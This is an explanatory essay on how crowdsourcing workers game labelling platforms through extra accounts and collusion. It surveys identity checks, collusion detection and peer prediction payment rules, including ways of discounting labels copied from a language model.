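Someone in a country where a platform doesn't recruit may buy a single account and do the work properly, which isn't gaming in the sense used here. It breaks the platform's rules and would spoil a survey of Europeans, but it doesn't harm a set of bird labels. *The Secret Life of Data Labelers* reports that labellers share advice in private WhatsApp groups and learn to keep several accounts in case a platform suspends one for breaking its rules. Harsh or mistaken suspensions probably make spare accounts more tempting for honest workers too.

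### What identity checks cost

If a platform checks identity, a worker needs another person's documents, and often their face, to open a second account. That is expensive for someone who wants 20 accounts, but fairly cheap for someone who wants only one more. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* describes certification by a trusted authority as the only approach that could eliminate such attacks completely. It also warns that someone must ensure each person gets only one identity, which in practice takes manual or in-person work, and that the authority must find and cancel stolen identities.

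Selling an account gets around an identity check at sign-up, because the real owner passes the check and then hands over the login. To catch this, a platform has to check again later that the person working is the person who signed up.

Outlier, the Scale AI platform where people write prompts and rank chatbot answers, makes repeated checks of this kind. EconoTimes' *noyb Files Five EU Privacy Complaints Over Scale AI's Outlier Platform* (2026) reports that, under Scale AI's privacy policy, the company and contractors such as Persona, an identity-verification firm, may collect selfies, images of government ID, and audio or video recordings at sign-up and periodically afterwards. Popular AI reports that the policy allows Scale AI to keep verification data for up to two years after a worker's last contact with the company.

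These checks are one subject of noyb's October 2026 complaints under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. In *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers* (2026), noyb objects that Scale AI "forces workers to go through an invasive biometric verification to earn money". The group also alleges that Outlier repeated the checks without explanation, according to Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Complaints Against Scale AI* (2026), which relays reporting by Reuters. According to Rijo's *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers* (2026), the complaints also cover advertising and analytics trackers on workers' devices and requests for personal data that Scale AI allegedly never answered.

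Scale AI called the allegations "unfounded and inaccurate" in a statement to Reuters that EconoTimes quotes. The company said it uses its tools to verify identities, prevent fraud, protect clients' confidential information and pay people accurately.

Preventing fraud is a good reason to collect some of this data, but not all of it. Comparing faces can reveal that one person holds two accounts, or that an account has passed to someone else. It is hard to see how sending details of a worker's activity to LinkedIn or Facebook would reveal either. Rijo quotes a noyb lawyer who asks, "Why should LinkedIn or Facebook know which tasks you're working on?"

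Scale AI's other defence, that workers consent, is weak when refusing means losing paid work. Popular AI points out that Scale AI's own notice about a separate tool, which captures images of workers' screens, cites the company's "legitimate interests" rather than consent as the legal basis under the GDPR. That basis requires weighing the company's needs against workers' rights. Workers can refuse the tool, but they then can't start or continue paid sessions on projects that require it.

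It is hard to judge whether identity checks are worthwhile without knowing how many puppet accounts they stop, and Scale AI gave no figure in its reported reply. Whatever the number, the checks exclude honest workers who lack accepted documents, and may deter others who don't want to give a video of their face to a company they have never heard of. By noyb's count, Outlier has more than 900,000 workers, so if a check wrongly rejected 1 percent of them, about 9,000 people would lose access to work.

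For a one-off survey that pays less than a dollar, requesters can try less intrusive checks. Wang and colleagues suggest storing a random code in the browser, as their PIN study did by accident, or grouping accounts with similar typing and mouse movements. They also propose a small learning test, in which people search the same display for a particular character four to six times. Someone new to the display should get faster with practice, while someone who has already seen it under another account should be fast from the start. The researchers haven't yet tried this test on known puppets, and a naturally quick person could be mistaken for one.

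## Agreed fake answers

Paying workers for matching answers gives them a reason to settle on an answer before they look at the task. One person with several accounts can do this, and so can separate people, sometimes without communicating. Collusion is coordination among workers so that their answers match, or pass checks, without each of them doing the task. An early and well-documented concern about collusion arose from a game that awarded only points.

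### The ESP Game

*Labeling Images with a Computer Game* (von Ahn and Dabbish, 2004) describes the ESP Game, in which two strangers see the same picture and each types words that the other might be typing. They can't communicate or see each other's guesses. Once both have typed the same word, it becomes a label for the picture, and they score points and move to the next one. They get a large bonus for matching on 15 pictures in two and a half minutes. Players aren't told to describe the picture, but it is all they have in common, so describing it is the easiest way to match.

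Between August 9 and December 10, 2003, 13,630 people produced 1,271,451 labels for 293,760 pictures, and 33 of those people played more than 1,000 games each. The labels were also good. Fifteen people who hadn't played looked at six labels for each of 20 pictures and judged only 1.7 percent of the labels unrelated to the picture.

Von Ahn and Dabbish worried that a large group could agree to type "a" for every picture, for instance by posting the idea on a popular website. Those players would match at once, and the game would record "a" as a label. The paper describes six defences:

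- Random pairing. The server starts games every 30 seconds and pairs waiting players at random, so friends who log in together probably won't meet. This stops private arrangements between a few people, but not a strategy that thousands of players know.
- Address checks. Partners must have different internet addresses, which stops people from playing with themselves over a single connection.
- Recorded partners. The server can pair a player with a recording of someone's guesses from an earlier game. If the recording predates the plan to type "a", the plan fails. A recording of a cheat would have the opposite effect.
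- Timing alarms. Typing "a" is quicker than thinking of a word, so a sharp fall in the average matching time suggests a mass strategy. A small group would barely change the average.
- Banned words. Players couldn't reuse words that earlier pairs had matched on for the same picture. Von Ahn and Dabbish suggested also banning any word that a pair had already matched on during its session, so that "a" would work only once per game.
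- A threshold of several pairs. The game can wait until several pairs have agreed on a word before accepting it. This catches players who get around the session ban by numbering their answers, because the same picture would have to come up in the same position for several cheating pairs.

If a tenth of all players follow a public strategy, random pairing puts two of them together in 1 percent of games. If one pair is enough to create a label, a picture that appears in 20 games has an 18 percent chance of getting a fake one. The chance falls to about 0.1 percent if the game requires two pairs and bans repeated answers within a session, which forces the cheats to number their answers. The live game required only one pair, and the session ban was only a proposal. Von Ahn and Dabbish thought some cheating was tolerable for image search, which already returned many irrelevant pictures.

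### Odd words in Google's version

Google licensed the game and called it Google Image Labeler, according to Carnegie Mellon University. It launched in 2006. Players could see their partners' words after each game, and within weeks some noticed words unrelated to the pictures, such as "carcinoma", "accretion", "congenita" and "bequeathing". Most of the first-hand evidence comes from players' comments under *Google Image Labeler Game*, a blog post by Matt Cutts, then a Google engineer.

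One commenter pasted seven of these words for a picture of a stamp and matched on "bequeathing" with a partner whose other guesses were "yellow" and "stamp". Another commenter saw "diphosphonate" among a picture's banned words, which suggests the game had already accepted it as a label. A third planned to paste "miscellany" for as many pictures as possible to see if it would catch on.

It is unclear who started this. Commenters blamed spammers promoting lucrative search terms, automated scripts, Google's recorded partners and a secret experiment. One thought players who wanted quick matches had settled on the words. Another pointed out that the odd words always came first and appeared almost instantly, which fits a script or a recording better than a person typing. But a recording of someone cheating would look the same, so several of these explanations could be partly right.

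Google reportedly filtered out the words by February 2007. The comments don't show how many bad labels the game accepted, and one reported match is weak evidence of widespread coordination. But they suggest how a nonsense word could spread. Once some partners use "bequeathing", a player can paste it in alongside honest guesses in a second, and doing so can only help their score.

### Agreement pay as a two-player game

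Suppose a requester asks two workers whether a picture shows an owl and pays each of them 5 cents if their answers match. Half of the pictures show owls. Looking properly takes effort worth 1 cent to a worker and gives the right answer 85 percent of the time.

Two workers who look at the item will match if both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability 0.85² + 0.15² = 0.745. Each earns 5 × 0.745 − 1 = 2.7 cents on average. A worker who always says "yes" matches an honest partner half the time. The table gives each worker's average earnings in cents, after subtracting the value of their effort.

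| | B looks | B always says "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| A looks | A 2.7, B 2.7 | A 1.5, B 2.5 |
| A always says "yes" | A 2.5, B 1.5 | A 5, B 5 |

In an equilibrium, neither worker gains by being the only one to change strategy. Honest work is an equilibrium in this game because, if both workers look, one who switches to always saying "yes" earns 2.5 cents instead of 2.7. Always saying "yes" is also an equilibrium, because a worker who starts looking while the other doesn't drops from 5 cents to 1.5. This is an uninformative equilibrium, meaning one in which all workers ignore the task, and it pays nearly twice as much as honest work. The requester sees agreement rise from 75 to 100 percent and may conclude that the data have improved.

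The honest equilibrium is also fragile. If more than 6 percent of possible partners always say "yes", a worker earns more by doing the same. Doubling the reward raises that threshold to 19 percent, but no reward can raise it above 33 percent. If looking at the task costs a worker more than about 1.2 cents, honest work is no longer the best choice even when everyone else is honest. Peer prediction rules, which use more elaborate ways to score answers against other workers' answers, are designed to remove the advantage of answering without looking.

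### Matching without a conversation

Workers who want their answers to match without looking at the task need to know which answer the others will choose. They can agree on one in a chat group, but they don't have to if one answer is obvious.

Suppose only one picture in ten shows an owl. Honest workers then answer "no" 78 percent of the time, including their mistakes. A worker who always says "no" therefore matches an honest partner on 78 percent of pictures and earns 3.9 cents, while one who looks at the pictures still earns 2.7, so honest work is no longer an equilibrium. Each worker can discover this alone by noticing that owls are rare.

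A milder version of this happened with free text. In the webmasters' forum post *Google Image Labeler*, riospace (2006) described how players drifted towards the least descriptive words because they matched faster. For a picture of Angelina Jolie, they would type "women" instead of her name.

Jain and Parkes (2013), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the ESP Game*, show why this is stable. In their model, a player chooses how hard to think, then the order in which to type the words that come to mind. Low effort brings only common words to mind, while high effort draws on every word that suits the picture. If players only want to match quickly, making little effort and typing the most common words first is an equilibrium unless all words are equally common.

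The resulting labels are usually true, so this is much less harmful than everyone typing "a", but they add little. Jain and Parkes cite a study of Google Image Labeler by Weber and colleagues, who wrote a program that guessed labels from a picture's banned words without seeing the picture. If "man" is banned, for example, "guy" is a likely label. On pictures with at least one banned word, the program agreed with a human player 81 percent of the time.

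Google awarded more points for specific words, but Weber and colleagues thought the difference was too small. Jain and Parkes prove that high effort can be an equilibrium if players prefer to match on rare words, given certain assumptions about word frequencies and points. In practice, the designer doesn't know in advance which words suit a picture, so Jain and Parkes suggest adjusting the points later, as more people play.

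The same temptation arises when a requester pays workers for choosing the winning answer. In *Tuning the Diversity of Open-Ended Responses From the Crowd*, Lasecki, Homan and Bigham (2018) let workers propose an answer, vote for an existing one or abstain, with a bonus for proposing or choosing the eventual winner. They hide the vote counts so that workers can't simply follow the majority. They don't directly study manipulation, but acknowledge that a strategic worker would still vote for the answer expected to win. In their worst case, where every worker is guessing, larger bonuses can bring in more bad data because guessing then pays better than abstaining.

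### Why two options are worse than free text

Two people who type random words will almost never match, but two people who choose randomly between "cat" and "dog" will match half the time. Yu and Yan explain in *Security Design in Human Computation Games* that the ESP Game would work badly for a two-option task because it lets players keep guessing until they match, so a pair could match on every picture without looking.

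Most of the other defences fail as well. A timing alarm can't separate cheats from honest players, who can also recognise a cat quickly. Banning the correct answer leaves players with only the wrong one, and a session-long ban would end the game after two pictures. Requiring several pairs to agree on a label doesn't help much either, because if many players always say "cat", cheating pairs will all give the same wrong label to every dog.

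Yu and Yan therefore designed a new game, in which two teams of two compete to identify cats and dogs. Each player gets one guess per picture, and the first team whose members disagree loses the round. Strangers who try to work out a joint strategy by trial and error therefore risk losing rounds. But the rule doesn't penalize two people who both say "cat" every time, since they never disagree. Against them, the game has to rely on random pairing, address checks and check questions, which reduce the number of new labels.

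In a pilot, 1,585 of the 1,613 labels (98 percent) were correct. However, the players were volunteers from a university department and a local software company. They had little reason to cheat, so the pilot is a weak test of the game's resistance to collusion.

### Sabotage, copying and shared tools

Some people collude to change the result. *Collusion Detection and Ground Truth Inference in Crowdsourcing for Labeling Tasks* (Song, Liu and Zhang, 2021) cites the example of Amazon's Canadian site, which accidentally revealed the identities of thousands of book reviewers in 2004. Many of the anonymous reviews came from authors' friends and relatives, or from competitors. This adversarial collusion is closer to poisoning than to gaming, because the false result is the goal.

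Other people only want to avoid work. *Detecting Non-Adversarial Collusion in Crowdsourcing* (KhudaBukhsh, Carbonell and Jansen, 2014) studies groups in which one person rates products and the others copy the ratings with small changes. The copiers don't care how the products score, but they can still distort the results. If five people rate a product 2, 3, 5, 5 and 5, the average is 4. If the three 5s come from one person's judgement, they should count once, and the average should be 3.3.

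KhudaBukhsh and colleagues obtained ratings of 20 products by 123 people from a large e-commerce company. Thirty-six of the raters later admitted to colluding, in about six groups of two to 11 people. They meant no harm, but their copying shifted the average rating by at least 5.3 percent for half of the products, and by 17.9 percent for the worst affected.

Workers who have never met can also give matching answers because they all pasted the task into the same language model. This isn't collusion in the sense used here, since the workers haven't coordinated, but Zhang and colleagues count it as collusion because it has a similar effect on the data. The difference affects the choice of defence, because random assignment can separate friends who copy from each other but does nothing about strangers who use the same model.

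### Detecting collusion from the answers

High agreement is weak evidence of collusion, because two excellent workers also agree. Shared mistakes are stronger evidence. If two workers label the same 200 yes/no pictures and each gets about 85 percent right, they will both be wrong on about four or five pictures if their errors are independent, and on about 30 if one copies the other. The difference is less clear on hard pictures, since honest workers often get the same ones wrong.

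Ratings have no correct answer, so KhudaBukhsh and colleagues look for shared deviations from the crowd instead:

1. Subtract each product's average rating from every rating it received.
2. For each pair of raters, calculate the cosine similarity of what remains. This is 1 if the two deviate from the crowd in the same pattern and around 0 if their deviations are unrelated.
3. Flag the pair if the similarity exceeds 0.85.

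On the company's data, the method caught 94.7 percent of the colluders, and 85.7 percent of the people it flagged were colluders. These figures imply that it wrongly flagged six of about 85 honest raters, or 7 percent. They also imply 38 colluders, although the paper reports 36 admissions. Some of the six may have copied without admitting it. But the researchers chose the cutoff by experiment, so the method may do worse on new data.

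When the researchers counted each detected group as a single rater, the largest shift in the averages fell from 17.9 to 2.9 percent. They warn that the detection method could wrongly flag people with very similar tastes, and that it may work less well on tasks with right answers, because honest workers will also agree on those.

Song and colleagues developed a method for tasks with right answers. It estimates each worker's accuracy and, for each pair of workers, the probability that they collude on a task. In a simulation where five of ten workers always gave the same random answer, majority voting was right only about half the time, while the new method was right more than 80 percent of the time when there were enough tasks.

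On real data, the results depended heavily on what the researchers assumed about honest workers. In one dataset, 39 people identified two similar species of blue bird in 108 pictures, which gives 741 pairs of workers.

| Assumption about honest workers | Pairs flagged | Accuracy of the final labels |
|---|---|---|
| All are equally accurate | 446 | 75.9% |
| Each has a different accuracy | 305 | 58.3% |
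| Each has a different accuracy for each species | 0 | 88.0% |

Nobody knows whether any of these people colluded, but the last assumption gave by far the best labels, so the flags were probably false alarms. People who confuse the two species in the same way will make many of the same mistakes without ever talking to each other. A requester who made the first assumption would have suspected collusion in 60 percent of all pairs.

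The method can also fail if a large group always gives wrong answers on purpose, because their answers then look correct. Song and colleagues note that a few check questions would expose such a group. However, *All That Glitters Is Gold* (Checco, Bates and Demartini, 2018) shows that workers who pool notes can recognise reused check questions. Requesters therefore have to keep replacing them.

*Incentivizing an Unknown Crowd* (2021) goes further and calls collusion impossible to detect without true labels. This claim is too strong for careless copying, as the results on product ratings show, but it holds for a group that keeps its shared answers statistically indistinguishable from honest ones. In the paper's model, the platform can pay extra to learn how much effort workers made.

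Random assignment makes coordination harder. *Sequential Peer Prediction* (2016) proposes giving workers sets of tasks that overlap only partly, so that each task has at least two workers but no two workers have identical sets. This is meant to prevent elaborate schemes, but a group can still agree to give every task the same label, whichever tasks its members receive.

To detect workers who copy the same language model, Zhang and colleagues suggest that the requester collect the model's labels too. Suppose the requester looks only at pictures that the model labelled "owl". Two workers who copied the model will both answer "owl" every time, so their answers won't be correlated within this set. Two workers who looked at the pictures will both tend to say "falcon" where the model mistook a falcon for an owl, and that correlation is evidence of real work. Unlike most detectors of machine-written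 text, this method can be used on multiple-choice answers, but it probably works best when the requester's model makes the same mistakes as the one the workers used.

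## Paying for truthful answers when no answer key exists

Paying workers when their answers match rewards them for saying what they expect others to say, even when nobody colludes. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, gives the example of a worker who recognises an Iberian lynx but doubts that a partner will. The worker earns more by typing "lynx", so the requester loses the more precise label.

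Peer prediction rules, which also score workers against one another, are meant to fix this by making honesty a worker's best response when the others are honest. Lehmann reviews more than 25 of them. Some work only if the requester knows in advance how the answers are likely to be distributed. Rules that rely only on workers' answers always have other equilibria in which nobody does the work.

### Scoring an answer as a forecast

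Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed the original rule in 2005. It uses what one worker sees in a picture as evidence of what the next will see. Suppose one picture in ten shows an owl, and workers who look are right 85 percent of the time. They report an owl in 22 percent of pictures. The chance that a second worker reports an owl rises to 42 percent if the first sees one and falls to 16 percent if the first does not.

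The requester therefore treats a "yes" as a forecast that the second worker will say "yes" with probability 0.42, and a "no" as a forecast of 0.16. The requester then scores the forecast with a proper scoring rule, a formula that gives people their best average score when they state their real belief. One such formula is 1 − (*x* − *f*)², where *f* is the forecast and *x* is 1 if the second worker says "yes" and 0 otherwise.

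With an honest partner, a worker who sees an owl earns an average of 0.76 for answering "yes" and 0.69 for answering "no". A worker who sees no owl earns an average of 0.86 for "no" and 0.80 for "yes". Honesty is now an equilibrium, whereas under agreement pay, with owls this rare, a worker did better by always answering "no".

*Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* (2016) names two obstacles to using such rules. To calculate the 0.42 and 0.16, the requester has to know the prior (here, how common owls are) and how accurate workers are. Workers may also earn as much or more in other equilibria as they do by answering honestly. In the example, workers who all say "no" without looking score 0.97 each, while honest workers average 0.84.

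The reward for looking is also small. With an honest partner, a worker who always says "no" scores about 0.015 points less than one who looks. If a worker values the effort of looking at 1 cent, the requester has to pay nearly 70 cents per point to make looking worthwhile. The requester can subtract a fixed sum from every payment to keep the total down.

### Asking workers to predict the crowd

Prelec's Bayesian truth serum (2004) works without the requester knowing the prior. Each worker gives an answer and also predicts what share of the others will give each answer. Workers earn points for accurate predictions and for giving answers that are more common than people predicted. If 30 percent of workers say "owl" and the typical prediction was 20 percent, "owl" earns ln(0.30/0.20) = 0.41 points, while the other answer earns ln(0.70/0.80) = −0.13. The idea is that people who hold a view tend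 to think it more common than others do, so they should expect the crowd to underestimate it.

Honesty is an equilibrium under this rule if everyone starts from the same beliefs and the crowd is very large. Lehmann notes that public datasets often show people starting from very different beliefs, and that dishonest equilibria can pay at least as much. Three labels per picture are also far too few for the original rule. Later versions work with as few as three people, but Dasgupta and Ghosh point out in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* (2013) that one of them gives workers the maximum reward if they all give the same answer every time.

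### Paying less for unanimous answers

Jurca and Faltings showed that when pay for a yes/no question depends on one partner's answer, workers can always earn more by all giving the same answer than by answering honestly. To prevent this, they proposed in 2009 comparing each worker's answer with those of everyone else in a group of at least four, and paying most for an answer that matches the majority but not everyone. Unanimous answers can then pay less than honest ones or no longer be an equilibrium. However, the requester still has to know the prior, and a group can still settle on a fixed split in which three people always say "yes" and one always says "no".

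*Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) instead keeps the other equilibria but makes them pay less than honesty. This version also requires full knowledge of the prior, according to *Learning and Strongly Truthful Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2020).

### The trick-or-treat experiment

*Trick or Treat* (Gao, Mao and colleagues, 2014) tested several of these payments on Mechanical Turk. Players were told that a group of children had visited one of two houses, each equally likely. M&M's made up 20 percent of the sweets in one house and 70 percent in the other, and the rest were gummy bears. Each player secretly received one sweet and told a clown which kind it was, and the clown paid according to everyone's claims.

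Groups of three or four stayed together for 20 or 30 rounds. Players couldn't talk to each other, but they could see a summary of earlier claims. Each player got $1 plus a bonus equal to their average reward per round. About 100 groups played under each of the four peer prediction rules, and another 411 people played alone for a flat reward.

| Payment | Honesty pays | Unanimity pays | Behaviour by the end |
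|---|---|---|---|
| One partner, "M&M's" pays more | $0.91 | $1.50 or $1.20 | About 46% of groups all said "M&M's"; about 5% were honest |
| One partner, both answers pay the same | $0.98 | $1.50 | 36% of groups all said "gummy bears"; under 4% were honest |
| Three partners, unanimity not an equilibrium | $0.90 | $0.80 | Under 5% of groups settled on a three-to-one split; none were honest |
| Three partners, unanimity pays badly | $0.50 | $0.15 | Under 2% of groups were unanimous; none were honest |
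| Flat reward, playing alone | $0.90 | | Two thirds of players were honest throughout |

The payments designed to prevent unanimity worked, but they didn't make groups honest. In the three-partner game where unanimity was not an equilibrium, more than half of the players answered almost at random, perhaps because the payment rule was hard to work out. Gao and colleagues conclude that peer prediction may do harm when honesty takes about as much effort as strategic play.

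Labelling pictures differs from the experiment because looking takes effort. The players already knew which sweet they had, so those on flat pay gained nothing by lying, but a labeller on flat pay saves time by not looking. Lehmann raises this objection and adds that repeated rounds made it easy for players to learn to coordinate. The flat-pay players also had no one to coordinate with, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the payment from the effect of playing alone.

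Results from experiments with other payment rules are mixed. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) cites a 2014 study by Faltings and colleagues in which uninformative equilibria did not appear to be a problem. Workers in that study had many possible answers to choose from, which makes it harder to settle on the same one without talking.

In most tests of the Bayesian truth serum, researchers tell participants that honesty will earn them the most, without explaining the formula. Lehmann calls this the "intimidation method" and finds that it works fairly reliably. In one experiment by Weaver and Prelec, people making real donations gave 44 percent of their earnings, while people answering hypothetically said they would give 77 percent. Among people who had been told that honesty paid best, the hypothetical figure was 47 percent. Telling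 participants this might work just as well with a different formula, or with none. The claim may also be untrue, since honesty pays best only if the other participants are honest too.

Karger and colleagues had more success with a simpler message. They recruited 1,284 people on Prolific and told one group that they would earn the most by predicting the forecasts of people with a proven record. That group forecast more accurately than people on flat pay, and about as accurately as people paid according to what actually happened. But the forecasts of proven forecasters are close to an answer key, so the result is little evidence about comparing ordinary workers with one another. Lehmann concludes that the evidence is still too sparse and weak to recommend these rules for practical use, largely because most are too complicated to explain to the people they are meant to motivate.

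### Subtracting agreement across different tasks

Dasgupta and Ghosh found a way to reward agreement without rewarding everyone for saying "yes". Their rule needs workers who each answer several yes/no questions. In its simplest form, it works like this:

1. Worker A labels pictures 1 and 2, and worker B labels pictures 1 and 3. Neither knows which picture they share.
2. Each earns a point if their answers to picture 1 match.
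3. Each loses a point if A's answer to picture 2 matches B's answer to picture 3.

A match on two different pictures can only come from the workers' general habits, such as saying "yes" a lot. Subtracting such matches leaves the agreement that depends on the picture. The table gives average scores when half of the pictures show owls.

| What the two workers do | Match on the same picture | Match across pictures | Score |
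|---|---|---|---|
| Both look and are right 85% of the time | 0.745 | 0.5 | 0.245 |
| Both always say "yes" | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Both say "yes" at random 90% of the time | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0 |
| One looks, the other always says "yes" | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Both look and report the opposite | 0.745 | 0.5 | 0.245 |
| Both say "yes" if the photo is wider than it is tall | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The last row assumes that half of the photos are wide and that a photo's shape is unrelated to whether it shows an owl. This case is the main gap in the rule, because the workers in it earn twice as much as honest ones without looking for an owl.

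Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that, if that kind of shortcut is ruled out, full effort and honest answers form an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium pays workers more. The requester doesn't need to know how accurate each worker is or exactly how common owls are, and a few labels per picture are enough. The proof assumes that the pictures are independent and alike before anyone looks at them, that workers who look are right at least half the time, and that workers who don't look can only guess. It also assumes partners don't know each other's identity, so friends can't make private arrangements.

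The size of the reward depends on the mix of pictures. If owls appear with probability *P* and honest workers are right with probability *p*, the average score is 2(2*p* − 1)²*P*(1 − *P*). The paper's version leaves out the 2. If half the pictures show owls and looking takes 1 cent of effort, a point must be worth just over 4 cents to make looking worthwhile. If one picture in ten shows an owl, the average score falls to 0.088 and a point must be worth more than 11 cents. If one in a hundred does, a point must be worth about a dollar.

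Scores also depend on luck. If a batch has 100 shared pictures, a tenth of which show owls, and each subtraction uses fresh pictures, an honest worker has about a 10 percent chance of scoring zero or less. The theory usually assumes that workers care only about their average earnings, but someone who needs the money this week may prefer flat pay. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) raises the related concern that rules that reward effort may unfairly disadvantage people with little time, few resources or little familiarity with the task.

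### Questions with more than two answers

The rule can fail when workers easily confuse some answers. Suppose a job has equal numbers of pictures of owls, hawks and falcons. Workers always recognise an owl, but they mistake hawks for falcons, and falcons for hawks, 40 percent of the time. Honest workers score 0.68 − 0.33 = 0.35. If they all label every hawk and falcon "hawk", they always match on the same picture, so they score 1 − 0.56 = 0.44 and earn more, even though the requester wanted the two birds told apart.

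Shnayder and colleagues prove that the simple rule is safe when seeing one answer makes every other answer less likely to come from a partner. They checked this condition against 325,523 grades that students in online courses gave one another on 104 questions. It held for about a third of the questions with three possible grades and for none with more. The condition fails if, for instance, a student who thinks an essay deserves 2 out of 5 has more reason to expect a 3 from somebody else.

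Their alternative, correlated agreement, changes what counts as a match. For each pair of answers *i* and *j*, the requester calculates

Δ = P(A says *i* and B says *j*) − P(A says *i*) × P(B says *j*).

If Δ is positive, the two answers occur together more often than by chance, and they count as a match both when adding points and when subtracting them. In the example, "hawk" and "falcon" would therefore match, and honest workers now score 0.44, the same as workers who merge the two birds.

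The payment rule guarantees that no strategy pays more than honesty, and that answering without looking at the task pays strictly less. This holds with only two workers and three tasks if the requester knows which answers tend to go together. Otherwise, the requester has to estimate those patterns from answers to many tasks.

As the hawks and falcons show, some strategies can still tie with honesty. Kong and Schoenebeck explain why using mutual information, which measures how much one worker's answers reveal about another's. *Securely Trading Unverifiable Information without Trust* (2019) describes their approach as paying workers for mutual information, which they can't increase by processing their answers. Swapping every "yes" and "no" doesn't reduce it either, so two workers who both do this score as well as honest ones. Shnayder and colleagues consider such swaps unlikely because they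 take coordination and bring no extra pay. A requester can also detect a complete swap with a few check questions. Merged labels are a more likely problem because they spare workers a difficult judgement.

### When an irrelevant feature pays better

*Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) shows that shortcuts such as the shape of a photo are a problem for the whole family of rules. Students grading essays, for example, could all judge by length or the number of grammatical mistakes.

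Their proof assumes a job with a visible feature that leads workers to match exactly as often, and in the same pattern, as honest work does. A requester who sees only the answers and doesn't know what pattern honest work should produce must pay the same for both. Since noticing the feature takes no effort, workers are better off using it. The proof shows that no rule of this kind is safe in every job, but not that every job has such a feature.

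Honest work is still an equilibrium in the photo example. A worker who goes by shape while the partner looks for owls scores 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. Ignoring effort, going by shape pays better than looking for owls only once about a third of possible partners do it. If a point is worth 10 cents and the effort of looking costs a worker the equivalent of 1 cent, the threshold falls to 19 percent. Strangers would have to pick the same feature out of many, which may be hard unless one is obvious or somebody posts it in a forum. Shnayder and colleagues also cite simulations in which workers gradually learn which strategies pay. Honesty was considerably more stable under rules that make it pay best, although it loses that advantage when workers can find a shortcut.

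### Peer prediction combined with spot checks

A requester who can get some trusted answers could compare workers' answers with an expert's on a few tasks. For the remaining tasks, Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown argue that flat pay is better than peer prediction.

Suppose an expert who is never wrong checks a share *s* of the answers, each point is worth 10 cents, and looking at a picture costs the worker 1 cent. On a checked picture, the worker gains a point for matching the expert's answer and loses one for matching the expert's answer to a different picture. Honest workers make the first match 85% of the time and the second half the time, so they average 0.85 − 0.5 = 0.35 points, or 3.5 cents, per checked picture. Workers who answer by the photo's shape average zero.

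With flat pay for unchecked answers, workers gain by looking only if 3.5*s* > 1, where *s* is the share of answers the expert checks, so the expert has to check 29 percent. With the multi-task rule for unchecked answers, workers who all go by shape earn 5(1 − *s*) cents and honest workers earn 3.5*s* + 2.45(1 − *s*) − 1, so honest workers earn more only if the expert checks at least 59 percent. Raising the value of a point to 50 cents lowers the first requirement to 6 percent but the second only to 45 percent, because it also raises the reward for matching on shape.

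A worker's best choice under flat pay doesn't depend on what anyone else does, but under peer prediction the checks also have to outweigh the reward for following the crowd. The paper proves a general version of this result and applies it, under fairly mild conditions, to rules from 12 earlier papers, including the multi-task rule and correlated agreement.

One objection is that the proof minimises the number of checks but ignores the cost of the rewards, so it suits a class, where teachers hand out marks, better than a market, where requesters pay cash. Dasgupta and Ghosh had also argued that checking enough answers to motivate workers would be very wasteful. Preference data may have no trusted answer to check against, since an expert's choice of the best chatbot reply is only another opinion.

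De Alfaro and colleagues proposed a compromise for classrooms. Teachers check the grades that a top layer of students give, and those grades then serve as the standard for the layer below, and so on. Honesty is the only equilibrium if the checks on the top layer are strong enough, but students have to know which layer they are in.

Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that, under their rule, even a small chance of a trusted partner on each task makes honesty essentially the only equilibrium. But their model has no irrelevant features. In the photo example, about two thirds of partners would have to be honest for a worker to do better by looking, so a few trusted partners would not be enough.

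### Discounting a language model's answers

Workers can coordinate by copying a language model's answers, just as they can by using the shape of a photo, and they only have to agree on using a popular chatbot. If the chatbot labels half of the pictures "owl", two workers who copy it score 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 under the multi-task rule.

Zhang and colleagues remove this reward by adding the requester's own set of model labels to correlated agreement. The rule still compares two workers on a shared picture, but it chooses the picture for the subtraction from those the model gave the same label. Two workers who submit identical copies of the model's answers match on both comparisons and score 1 − 1 = 0.

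Honest workers still score above zero, but their scores fall as the model improves. If the model is right on 95 percent of balanced pictures and its errors are independent of the workers', honest workers who are right 85 percent of the time score 0.047, down from 0.245. A point then has to be worth more than 21 cents, instead of just over 4, to cover 1 cent of effort.

The requester also needs to calculate the score against the model the workers are copying. If the workers copy a different model that is equally accurate and makes independent mistakes, they score 0.17, more than three times as much as honest workers. Zhang and colleagues suggest calculating the score against several likely models and using the lowest result.

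The guarantees of these payment schemes depend on how workers cheat. If the labels from the requester's model account for nearly all of the correlation between copied answers, and between copied answers and the truth, no strategy beats honesty by more than a small margin. A weaker condition is enough to deter workers who answer some questions honestly and copy or guess the rest. After controlling for the model's labels, honest answers must be more strongly correlated with each other than copied answers are with each other or with honest ones.

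Zhang and colleagues tested these conditions with labels from five models, including GPT-4, and two sets of human judgements. In one set, Mechanical Turk workers had marked 3,459 social media comments as hateful, offensive or toxic. In the other, people on Prolific had rated 10,461 comparisons between two chatbot answers. The stronger conditions generally failed because repeated answers from the same model stayed correlated even after the adjustment. The weaker condition held when the requester used the same model as the cheats.

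They then replaced some of the real workers with simulated cheats who copied GPT-4, guessed at random or usually gave the most common answer. The table shows how often a real worker scored higher than a cheat, where 0.5 is no better than chance. Each method exceeded the figure in brackets in 90 percent of trials.

| Judgement | Simple agreement | Dawid–Skene | Correlated agreement | Adjusted for the model |
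|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful | 0.66 (0.45) | 0.81 (0.70) | 0.84 (0.75) | 0.85 (0.81) |
| Offensive | 0.80 (0.68) | 0.89 (0.82) | 0.92 (0.88) | 0.94 (0.91) |
| Toxic | 0.60 (0.40) | 0.85 (0.79) | 0.89 (0.83) | 0.91 (0.87) |
| Preferred answer | 0.65 (0.40) | 0.68 (0.41) | 0.70 (0.43) | 0.85 (0.77) |

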